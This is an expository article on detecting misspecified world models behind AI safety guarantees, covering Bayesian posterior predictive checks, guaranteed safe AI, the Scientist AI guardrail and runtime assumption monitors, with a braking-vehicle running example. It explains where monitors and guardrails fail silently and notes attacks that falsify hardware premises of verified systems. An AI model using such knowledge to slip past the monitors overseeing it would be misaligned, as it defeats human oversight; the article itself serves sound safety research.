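# Detecting a broken world model with posterior predictive checks and runtime assumption checking

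## World models, safety proofs and posterior estimates of harm

Posterior predictive checks and runtime assumption checks are two ways of detecting when the mathematical model behind a safety claim no longer describes the world. In a posterior predictive check, which comes from Bayesian statistics, an analyst simulates data from a fitted model and looks for ways in which the real data differ. In a runtime assumption check, which comes from the engineering of computer-controlled machines, a program tests whether the designers' assumptions still hold while the machine runs. Both matter to AI safety because some researchers want AI systems to carry quantitative safety guarantees, which nearly always depend on a model.

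A *world model* here is a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and how it responds to the system's actions. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) uses it to mean an internal representation that helps a system interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they will change. She notes that such representations are good at prediction but often do not include operating limits or safety constraints.

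An automated vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One engineer offers a proof that it will always stop in time, while another estimates the probability of a collision.

### A proof that the vehicle stops

A *formal proof* derives a conclusion from a model and stated assumptions through steps that a computer can check. Here the model is elementary mechanics. Let v be the speed and d the distance to the obstacle, and suppose the brakes always slow the vehicle at a rate a of at least b. The controller must start braking while v² ≤ 2bd still holds.

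During braking, v falls at the rate a and d falls at the rate v, so 2bd − v² changes at the rate 2v(a − b), which is never negative. Once v² ≤ 2bd is true, it therefore stays true, and if d reaches zero, v must be zero as well. With b at 5 m/s² and a speed of 20 m/s, the rule requires at least 40 metres.

This short argument covers every starting speed and distance that satisfy the rule, and every braking rate from 5 m/s² upwards, whether steady or fluctuating. No amount of test driving could cover all these cases. But the proof doesn't apply to braking rates below 5 m/s². On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the vehicle would need 100 metres to stop. With only 40 metres available, it would hit the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s, even though the proof contains no error.

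"The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s²" is an *assumption*, a condition on the world that must hold for a result about the model to apply to the real system. The algebra also depends on assumptions that are easier to overlook, namely that the brakes act at once, the sensor's reading of d is correct, and the obstacle does not move.

### A probability that it does not

The second engineer considers several theories of the road instead of committing to one braking rate. She gives each theory a probability before looking at any data, and these probabilities are the *prior*. After the data come in, she multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of those data under the theory, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. Averaging the theories' forecasts, weighted by the posterior, gives the *posterior predictive distribution*, the model's forecast of what will happen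 next, including the probability of a collision.

Say there are two theories, a dry road with prior 0.8 and a wet road with prior 0.2. The plan is to start braking 40 metres out. On the dry road this fails once in a thousand times; on the wet road, where the braking rate scatters around 5 m/s², it fails half the time. Now a camera frame arrives in which the road looks dry, and such a frame is ten times as probable on a dry road as on a wet one. The odds in favour of "dry" go from 4 to 1 up to 40 to 1, and the predicted probability of a collision is

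(40/41) × 0.001 + (1/41) × 0.5 ≈ 0.013.

If the operator tolerates a risk of 1%, this plan fails and the vehicle must brake earlier. A second, independent dry-looking frame would raise the odds to 400 to 1 and lower the risk to about 0.2%, so the plan would pass.

But suppose the road has a film of clear ice that looks like dry asphalt to the camera, and neither theory includes ice. This is called *misspecification*, which means that the true process is not among the possibilities the model allows. The assumption that it is among them is called *realizability*. Each new frame that looks dry moves the estimate closer to one in a thousand, even though a collision is almost certain.

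### Guaranteed safe AI

The research programme called guaranteed safe AI includes both proofs and probabilities of this sort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable; for the vehicle, it is that v is zero by the time d is. The *verifier* produces an auditable, quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows. The world model may be a single model or a distribution over many, so the framework covers both engineers' work.

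Under the definition, the world model should also cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and include too much rather than too little where feasible. One way to do this is *nondeterminism*, where the model allows a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check each one. The braking model, for example, allows any rate from 5 m/s² upwards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, as they doubt anyone can model it both legibly and accurately.

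"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At the lowest level, assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. The next levels are learned black-box simulators, then causal models audited by human experts, then models formally proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. The top level replaces the world model with a specification that must hold in every possible world. This removes the risk of a misspecified world model, but a claim about stopping distances can't reach that level because it would be false in some possible worlds with icy roads.

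A model can include its own unreliability, which is part of Dalrymple and colleagues' reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a vehicle that takes ten steps a second, with ε at one in a million, that lower bound is about 96.5% for an hour's driving. The formula is sound, but ε has to come from somewhere other than the proof.

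They also reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it is a reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are true. They grant that the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and say that people should therefore be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the model at run time.

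### The Scientist AI guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, the most developed proposal on the Bayesian side. Scientist AI is *non-agentic*, meaning that its designers intend it to have no goals of its own and only to answer questions with probabilities. One component generates theories that explain the available data. The prior gives shorter theories more weight, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight. A second component, a neural network called the inference machine, approximates the posterior predictive distribution, because nobody can compute the average over all theories exactly.

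The averaging is meant to keep the prediction from missing a possible harm. Ordinary training can settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If the action is harmful only under an explanation that training dropped, the prediction won't reflect the danger. An average over all of these explanations still includes the one that predicts harm.

Scientist AI can then serve as a *guardrail* between another AI system and the world. When the other system proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action causes harm, allowing for different plausible readings of the safety instructions. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio summarises this as rejecting an action if it is likely to cause harm. In the vehicle, the guardrail would sit between the planner and the brakes and would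 reject the plan to wait until 40 metres whenever the estimated risk exceeded 1%.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, tested a rule of this kind in simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the episode. The guardrail blocked any option whose posterior predictive probability of harm exceeded a threshold C. Over 10,000 episodes, a small C reduced deaths to zero, but with larger values the agent died often, because C applies to each action separately and the risk accumulates. If each of the 25 actions in an episode carried a 10% risk, the agent would die in about 93% of episodes.

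The simulation drew the hidden reward rule from the same set of rules that the agent's prior covered, so realizability was guaranteed: the true rule was always among the agent's theories. The result is therefore evidence about how to choose a threshold under that condition, but not about cases like the ice example, where the true theory is missing.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the current version of the proposal, distinguishes the true process that generates the data, P*, from the Bayesian posterior after n observations, Pₙ. The Predictor is a network trained to approximate Pₙ. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. If the odds are too much higher when it acts, the system withholds its prediction, which can trigger a safe fallback.

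The central theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, one whose guarded use would cause a specified harm with too high a probability. However, this probability of harm is the one under Pₙ, and Bengio and colleagues write that Pₙ can be mistaken because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Their theorems also do not settle whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards, they write. A Predictor that is "honest" in their sense may therefore still be wrong about ice. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also relies on independent verification and operational controls.

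### What connects the model to the world

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, have a compact way of writing down where the world comes in. They devised it for a survey of research on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Let m be the model and x the material that went into the design, such as training data or calibration logs. Let w be the real system and e the conditions that it meets in operation. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of m and x alone. An *operational guarantee* G is a claim about w and e which observation could refute. The assumption A concerns all four, and the schema is:

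Ĝ holds of (m, x) **and** A holds of (w, e, m, x) ⇒ G holds of (w, e).

Their own example of A is "no distribution shift", the assumption that what the system observes in operation follows the same distribution as the data behind the model. The two assurances for the vehicle also fit:

| | Proof | Posterior estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model (m) | Mechanics with a braking rate of at least b | Two theories of the road, with a prior |
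| Design material (x) | Brake tests that gave b = 5 m/s² | Camera frames and earlier road data |
| Abstract guarantee (Ĝ) | v is zero if d reaches zero | Predicted risk of the plan is at most 1% |
| Assumption (A) | The real brakes deliver 5 m/s², the sensor is correct, and so on | Roads and camera frames occur as often as the prior and the theories imply |
| Operational guarantee (G) | The vehicle stops before the obstacle | At most 1% of approved plans end in a collision, on average |

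The posterior expresses doubt only about which of the listed theories is true. It assumes that one of them is, unless the list includes the possibility that all the others are false. If roads are dry and wet in the proportions given by the prior, and frames arise as the theories imply, then the last row of the table follows by probability theory. If some roads are icy, it no longer follows, even though every step of the calculation is correct.

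The operational guarantee in the right-hand column is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns an average over many roads. On a wet road, the plan has a 50% chance of failing even when the estimate is 1.3%. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right and may be outvoted. They therefore also study guardrails that use the most cautious theory still plausible given the data, though these too need the true theory to have had some weight in the prior.

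Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for the guarantee, but in their schema the assumption A only implies the guarantee G. If A fails, G may or may not hold. For example, a vehicle with weak brakes may still stop if it was going slowly. An alarm that reports a broken assumption therefore means that the proof or estimate no longer gives a reason to expect safety, not that a crash is forecast.

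The worst case is a *silent failure*, in which the model is wrong in a way that matters for safety and no alarm comes before the harm. Avoiding it requires an observation that reveals the mismatch between model and world while there is still time to act. For the proof, the natural candidate is a direct measurement of the assumption, such as a light braking test that yields 2 m/s² when the proof requires 5. The estimate has no single assumed number to measure, so the natural candidate is an outcome that is very improbable under every theory on the list. A vehicle on clear ice that has not yet braked has produced neither observation.

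## Why a wrong model raises no alarm by itself

If a vehicle's model is wrong about braking on clear ice, no evidence of the error appears until the vehicle brakes on clear ice. A wrong model can also stay in use after the evidence has contradicted it, because neither Bayes' rule nor a proof checker compares the model as a whole with the data.

### Certainty about a false rate

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a sensor detects a small obstacle at 60 metres. She considers two hypotheses, detection rates of 0.2 and 0.6, and gives each a prior probability of one half. The true rate is 0.4. In 1,000 independent trials, the sensor detects the obstacle 400 times.

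A detection is three times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.2, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 3. A miss has probability 0.4 if the rate is 0.6 and 0.8 if the rate is 0.2, so each miss halves the odds. After 400 detections and 600 misses, the odds in favour of 0.6 are

3⁴⁰⁰ × (1/2)⁶⁰⁰ = (9/8)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁰ to 1.

The posterior probability that the detection rate is 0.6 is now within about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of 1, so the model predicts that the sensor will detect 60% of obstacles, when it actually detects 40%.

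Comparing the two rates directly with the data gives a very different impression. At a rate of 0.6, the engineer should expect 600 detections, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5. She observed 400, which is about 13 standard deviations lower, and the probability of so few is less than 1 in 10³⁵. The rate of 0.2 fits even worse, since it predicts only 200 detections. Posterior predictive checks make this kind of comparison systematically.

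The posterior doesn't show that the data are extremely improbable under both hypotheses, because the last step in Bayes' rule rescales the results to sum to one. Rescaling preserves the ratio between the two results but removes any sign that both were tiny. As long as at least one hypothesis gives the data some probability, however small, the posterior will sum to one over the listed hypotheses. Other methods can rule out every hypothesis, but Bayes' rule can't unless every hypothesis gives the data zero probability.

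Even the choice between the two false rates can depend on chance. Had there been 380 detections, which could easily happen at a true rate of 0.4, the odds would have been about 200,000 to 1 in favour of 0.2. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a similar example with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8 and a true rate of 0.5, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. In about a third of runs of 1,000 trials, the odds would still favour one of them, determined only by chance, by more than 10¹⁹ to 1.

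### The nearest wrong hypothesis

With enough trials, the posterior in the sensor example will almost always settle on 0.6. This may seem odd, since 0.2 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.4. But the distance that matters here is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q over outcomes x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times more probable an outcome is under the truth than under the hypothesis, and averages it over outcomes drawn from the truth. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. From a true rate of 0.4, it is about 0.081 to the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.105 to the hypothesis 0.2. The difference, 0.0236 before rounding, is the average amount each trial adds to the logarithm of the odds in favor of 0.6. Over 1,000 trials, this adds 23.6 on average, which corresponds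 to multiplying the odds by about 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this for independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the prior puts enough probability close to the hypothesis nearest the truth, and the set of hypotheses is not too complex, the posterior concentrates around that hypothesis as data accumulate. They note that the posterior keeps all its probability on the model even when the truth lies at some distance from the model.

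Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Berk. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart added that the posterior takes on a bell shape around the nearest hypothesis, although *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) points out that their general theorem assumes concentration at a certain rate. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that concentration needs more than some prior probability near the best hypothesis. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the usual smoothness conditions for a class of models where convexity can replace them.

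The nearest wrong hypothesis is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right regression curve, but her stated confidence may still be wrong. Suppose she estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes their standard deviation is 1 when it is really 2. With a flat prior, her 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the estimate, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The interval therefore contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, however many measurements she takes.

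Jewson describes this loss of coverage as a general consequence of misspecification. He also notes that more data gradually reduce the effect of a bad prior but generally do not fix a wrong *likelihood*, the part of the model that assigns probabilities to data under each hypothesis.

### Regression experiments with a slightly wrong model

Bayesian inference can end up with something worse than the nearest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this in simulations of ordinary linear regression, which models a quantity Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. Their learner averaged over models that used between zero and 50 inputs (100 in a second version), with a prior that favoured fewer inputs. Only the first four inputs actually affected Y, each with a weight of 0.1.

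In the runs where the model was correct, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40. In the wrong-model runs, a coin toss decided whether each data point was a zero point or a noisy one. Zero points had zero for every input and for Y, so they lay exactly on the true regression line. Noisy points followed the same formula as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20. The average variance was therefore still 1/40, and the true weights were unchanged. The learner's list still included a hypothesis with exactly the right weights, so the model's only error was assuming constant noise.

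In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, standard Bayesian inference performed excellently when the model was correct, but when the model was wrong it favored models with too many inputs and predicted badly. With 50 inputs, its squared error, averaged over time, was about three times the best achievable until it had seen 100 data points. It was also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with unlimited inputs, which their experiments support but do not prove.

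The problem comes from averaging the hypotheses' predictions. A mixture of several normal distributions can have a different shape from any one of them, and here it can fit the uneven noise better than the best single hypothesis does. The mixture then earns a good *log score*, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, even though its hypotheses are poorly weighted. An analyst who tracked only the log score, which is what Bayes' rule rewards, could easily miss the problem. She would also have to check the squared errors.

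Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair called SafeBayes, which raises the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. The algorithm tries a range of values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected log loss on each point for a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier points. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. A posterior that predicts well only as a mixture has a high total loss because its members predict badly individually, so the algorithm favours a smaller η.

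SafeBayes worked well in the experiments. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given error when the model was wrong as when it was correct, which is about what one would hope for when half the points carry little information. It did slightly worse than standard inference when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their data were "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether similar things happen with real data. The experiments are best read as showing that a common model with one innocent-looking false assumption can fail badly.

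A low learning rate η is an unreliable sign that a model is wrong. SafeBayes has been loosely compared to a predictive check, since it chooses an η far below 1 only if the posterior fails to concentrate. But in a related experiment with a correct model, it still usually chose 1/2 or 1/4, so a moderately low η is weak evidence that the model is wrong. A posterior can also concentrate on something false, and then SafeBayes would not choose an η far below 1. Lowering η doesn't correct the model either. In the sensor example, η = 0.4 would reduce the odds in favour of 0.6 from 17 billion to 1 to about 12,000 to 1, and the true rate would still not be on the list.

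The sensor model is easy to fix by allowing every rate from 0 to 1, and the posterior would then settle near 0.4. A similar change wouldn't fix the regression models, because they already allowed every value of every weight. Jewson reviews later repairs. Some tune the learning rate so that intervals contain the right value as often as they should, and others replace the log loss with one less sensitive to outliers. These repairs can make the conclusions more robust, but they still distribute probability over the hypotheses that the analyst supplied.

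### A valid theorem with a false premise

The problem is simpler for proofs. The theorem about the braking vehicle is a conditional statement, which can be true even when its premise is false. On ice the premise is false, so the theorem still holds, but we can't use it to determine whether the vehicle will stop.

A proof checker cannot detect that a model is wrong. Its input is a statement and a derivation, with no measurements of the road, so it would accept the same proof on an icy morning. Bayes' rule does take observations as input, but it cancels the part of the calculation that would expose a bad model.

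Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because every statement follows from a contradiction. If a designer assumed by mistake that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² and also that no road allows braking above 4 m/s², she could prove that the vehicle stops within a centimetre from any speed, and the checker would accept the proof.

Attackers have already compromised formally verified systems by making a premise of the proof false. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attacks that did this through the physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software assumes that the chips and memory execute the program as specified, so an attacker who can break that assumption does not need to find an error in the proof.

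### An allowance for model error

One response is to build an allowance for model error into the guarantee itself, as Dalrymple and colleagues do with the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a probability of model error ε = 0.001 at each step and n = 1,000 steps, the bound is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So if a model is right 99.9% of the time, a perfect proof relative to that model guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only 37%. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take the vehicle less than two minutes. To guarantee safety over the same period with a probability of 99%, ε, the chance that the model is wrong at any given step, would have to be about one in 100,000.

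The formula holds if the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, *given that it has been right so far*. An average failure rate of ε is not enough. Suppose the model fails exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at a random point. Each step then has a failure probability of 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without a failure is zero, not the 37% that the formula gives.

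Dalrymple and colleagues assume that there is "reason to believe" in some value of ε but do not explain how to obtain it. Neither the proof nor the posterior can supply it. In the sensor example, the posterior probability that the rate is not 0.6 is only 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Anyone who used that number as ε would conclude that the model was almost perfectly reliable, even though it is certainly wrong.

The remaining option is to estimate ε from experience. If engineers checked 300,000 independent steps and found no model error, they could claim with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in 100,000. But this holds only if future steps resemble the ones they checked, which is a further assumption about the world. They would also need to recognise a model error when it occurred, which requires comparing predictions with observations.

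### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have two answers to this, one about Bayesian learning and one about monitoring. The first concerns machine learning's tendency to be, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, confidently incorrect in novel situations. They write that Bayesian induction solves this problem in theory. The reasoning is the same as for the averaging in Scientist AI. If every wet road in the training images is also dark, an ordinary network may learn to detect darkness instead of water. A Bayesian learner keeps both explanations, and because they give different predictions for a wet road in bright sunlight, it is uncertain about that case. On this view, Bayesian methods should make such misgeneralisation rarer, or at least reveal it.

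This is an advantage only while the posterior still contains hypotheses that disagree. After 1,000 trials of the sensor, it effectively contains one. Critics add that much depends on the prior. If most of the networks that the prior favours have learned to rely on darkness, their average will rely on it too, and may be little better than an ensemble of ordinary networks. The critics seem to be right, because disagreement among hypotheses doesn't measure how far they all are from the truth.

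As a second answer, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and disabling the system if any appear. Switching a system off can be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

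One critic calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee, since a system proven safe would not need a monitor.

Defenders of the guarantee reply that it was always conditional on the world model, and that the monitor checks the condition. This is logically correct. The proof establishes that the vehicle stops if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and a monitor that measures the braking rate provides evidence about whether they do, so neither makes the other redundant.

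But the critic has a point about the word "guarantee", which suggests a claim about the vehicle when the proof supports only a claim about the model. Defenders sometimes answer that an imprecise model can still be right if it allows for more than will actually happen. For instance, a designer could assume braking of only 2 m/s², and the proof would then also cover the icy road. This makes the premise safer, but at 20 m/s the vehicle must now start braking 100 metres before an obstacle instead of 40. Any such proof also still depends on some premise. For something like human conversation, the critic doubts that anyone can find a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove anything useful.

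When it is uncertain whether the model is correct, much of the safety case depends on the monitor. If the model has a probability ε = 0.001 of failing at each step, it fails at some point in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. With a monitor that catches nine in ten of these failures in time, about 6% of runs still have a model failure without a timely alarm, even if the backup always works. A better model or monitor would reduce that figure, but a more rigorous proof would not.

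## Listing the assumptions and finding which can be observed

A monitor needs a condition to check, so the first practical step is to list the engineers' assumptions. For the braking vehicle, the list starts with the assumptions behind the algebra, such as that the brakes act at once and deliver at least 5 m/s². If a neural network finds obstacles in camera images, the engineers also assume that it will detect this one. They also assume that the brake tests behind the 5 m/s² figure represent the tyres and roads the vehicle will meet.

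Writing the list can expose a false assumption before anyone builds a monitor. For example, the assumption that brakes act instantly is false for all brakes. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 4 of the 40 metres to the obstacle, and a vehicle that then brakes at exactly 5 m/s² hits it at about 6.3 m/s.

### What researchers write down

Li and colleagues surveyed the assumptions researchers state when claiming guarantees for cyber-physical systems. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. In each paper they marked the guarantees, the assumptions behind them and any statement of what happens if an assumption fails. They looked for phrases like "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume".

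This produced 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Li and colleagues then compared the passages with one another to develop 14 tags for assumptions, in four categories. Because one assumption could carry several tags, the shares below are out of 637 tags. The vehicle examples are added for illustration.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tags | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The mathematical abstraction, how well it fits the real system, properties of neural networks | 53.8% | Speed and distance are enough to describe the situation |
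| External constraints | Other agents, people, faults, borrowed tools such as simulators | 19.0% | The obstacle does not move |
| Physical | Real dynamics, limits of the controls, starting conditions, timing | 18.7% | The brakes act at once |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The distance reading is correct |

The choice of abstraction (35.5%) and the validity of the model (14.3%) together account for half of the total. The two tags for neural networks make up only about 4%, although learned components are now common in these systems. Perception assumptions are also a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many researchers rely on accurate sensing without saying so. One paper in the survey explicitly assumes that at most k measurements are missing in any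 window of m. It claims safety only under that condition, which a program can check with a counter.

The percentages may be skewed. Li and colleagues warn that the abstraction tag may have absorbed assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception, and that their search terms favoured papers on modelling and verification. They also excluded research on human interaction, scheduling and security, which partly explains the small numbers for timing and human behaviour. Some papers may also have left out assumptions for lack of space.

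The survey also excluded assumptions that no observation could refute, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". This was sensible for a study of how to formalise assumptions, but we can't learn from its counts how many guarantees depend on assumptions that can't be checked.

Many of the assumptions that the papers do state are fairly easy to monitor. Many of their safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in a declared set of states, which a program can check at the start if it can measure the state. The papers also tend to express uncertainty as a fixed bound instead of a probability. A single measurement can disprove a bound on sensor error, but it usually takes many to disprove a claimed distribution of errors.

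### Working back from the guarantee

Engineers can ask which assumptions their guarantee depends on, instead of trying to think of everything that might go wrong. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed this approach, called *introspective environment modeling*, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that for a car in city traffic, a nondeterministic model of the environment would produce too many spurious bug reports, and that even defining all the variables that matter may be impossible. Seshia (2019) adds in *Introspective Environment Modeling* that it can be hard to predict which agents and objects an environment will contain, let alone how they will behave.

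In this approach, designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the system to meet its specification and can be checked efficiently while it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, these assumptions might concern traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles or an estimate of what their drivers intend. The assumptions still won't cover variables that the designers didn't think of.

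Seshia and colleagues write that the assumptions should ideally be the weakest that suffice. One assumption is *weaker* than another if it rules out fewer situations, so a guarantee that rests on it holds in more of them. But they accept that a stronger assumption may be necessary if the weakest one is too hard to monitor or too hard for a human operator to understand. At the time, they had extracted monitorable assumptions only in simple cases.

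*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes the weakest assumption for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

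They left the network out of the analysis and asked which sequences of estimates would keep the rest of the system safe. Their algorithm adds an error state to the model of the controller and aircraft, then works backwards to mark every state from which the model can reach the error before the network provides another estimate. It then merges states that an observer could not tell apart, and counts a merged state as an error if any of its members is one. The sequences that avoid all errors form the weakest assumption, meaning that the modelled system is safe with a given network if and only if that network's estimates satisfy it.

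The network can satisfy this assumption even when its estimate is wrong. The coarsest version of the model has three bands of position and three ranges of heading, so there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, three of these estimates are safe. One of the three wrongly places the aircraft in the middle band, but the controller still turns left.

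A monitor for this assumption would need the aircraft's true position, which the system can only estimate with a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second version that refers only to the estimates. They show that observing fewer signals never weakens the weakest assumption and may strengthen it, sometimes so much that no network could satisfy it. Here, a version with 303 possible estimates led to a manageable monitor with 301 states, which took about 82 seconds to compute.

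The monitor does not need the true position because the modelled aircraft starts from a known state and its movements depend only on the commands. The monitor therefore depends on the model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft skids, the monitor will keep checking the estimates against a position the aircraft is no longer in.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and calculated how often it would violate the assumption. When the aircraft was in the right-hand band, the network placed it there 60% of the time. The probability of a violation approached one as runs got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An operator would therefore have to expect interruptions even with the weakest assumption available.

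### When the weakest assumption is too weak to monitor

In the taxiway system, a monitor can reject a dangerous estimate before the controller acts on it, but it can't reject a physical condition such as ice. For the braking vehicle, the weakest assumption about the road is that it allows enough braking over the whole stop to bring the vehicle to rest within 40 metres. Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² for the first second and 6 m/s² after that. The vehicle covers 18 metres in the first second and another 21.3 before it stops, which leaves less than a metre to spare.

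The weakest assumption allows this case, while "at least 5 m/s² at every moment" rules it out. If there is no upper limit on how hard the vehicle might brake later, only the collision can show that the weakest assumption was false. An upper limit of, say, 8 m/s² helps very little, because a monitor could then raise an alarm only once v² exceeds 16d, when the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

The stronger assumption fails at the first reading below 5 m/s², when there may still be time to steer away. It also causes a false alarm whenever the brakes recover. It is usually still the better choice for a monitor, because an assumption that fails only when the harm is certain cannot give a useful warning.

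### Mining assumptions from simulations

Many models are too complicated for us to calculate the weakest assumption exactly. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) describes a program that learns an assumption from simulated runs instead. The program feeds random input signals into the model and labels each signal good or bad according to whether the output meets the requirement. It then tries formulas about the input over time, starting with the shortest, and adjusts the numbers in each formula to separate the good inputs from the bad.

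When a formula is accurate enough, a second program searches for an input that satisfies the formula but still produces a bad output. Any counterexample is added to the bad inputs, and learning continues. If the search finds none, the formula becomes the assumption.

In one test, the requirement was that a car should never exceed 120 miles per hour or 4,500 engine revolutions per minute. The program learned that the throttle has to stay below about 40.4 during a certain time interval. This formula classified 98% of 300 test signals correctly. A monitor that used the formula would miss any bad signal that the formula accepts. The search for counterexamples reduces this risk, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

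Mining can also produce an assumption that is too strong. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a component whose output became too large if one input fell below zero within three seconds of another. The program learned an assumption that forbade this within five seconds instead of three. They suggest that the training signals included no gaps between three and five seconds, so the program had no evidence that such gaps were safe.

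*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes EPIcuRus, a tool that learns an assumption from simulations. EPIcuRus then uses a model checker to try to prove that the component meets its requirement for every input the assumption allows. The paper compares three ways of learning the assumption on 32 combinations of requirements and types of input signal. Genetic programming, which evolves formulas by varying and recombining them, found a provable assumption in 31, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

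The hardest case was the component that controls a satellite's orientation. Gaaloul and colleagues had worked with the satellite's engineers to write an assumption that required a ten-term expression to stay between −1 and 1. When they set EPIcuRus to look for weak assumptions, it learned a similar one, but without a proof that it was sufficient. When they prioritized proof, it found simpler and stronger assumptions in about six hours.

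A weak assumption tends to be more complicated, which makes it harder to prove that it suffices, and it may refer to quantities that the system can't observe. An assumption mined from simulations describes what the simulated component needs. The real component may need more, and model checking doesn't remove this limitation.

### What a finite record can refute

A monitor has only a finite record of the past. *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (Pnueli and Zaks, 2006) calls a property of an endless run *monitorable* after a given record if some finite continuation would settle whether the property holds, whatever happened later. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) calls a property monitorable if such a continuation exists after every possible record. Its monitors return "true", "false" or "inconclusive".

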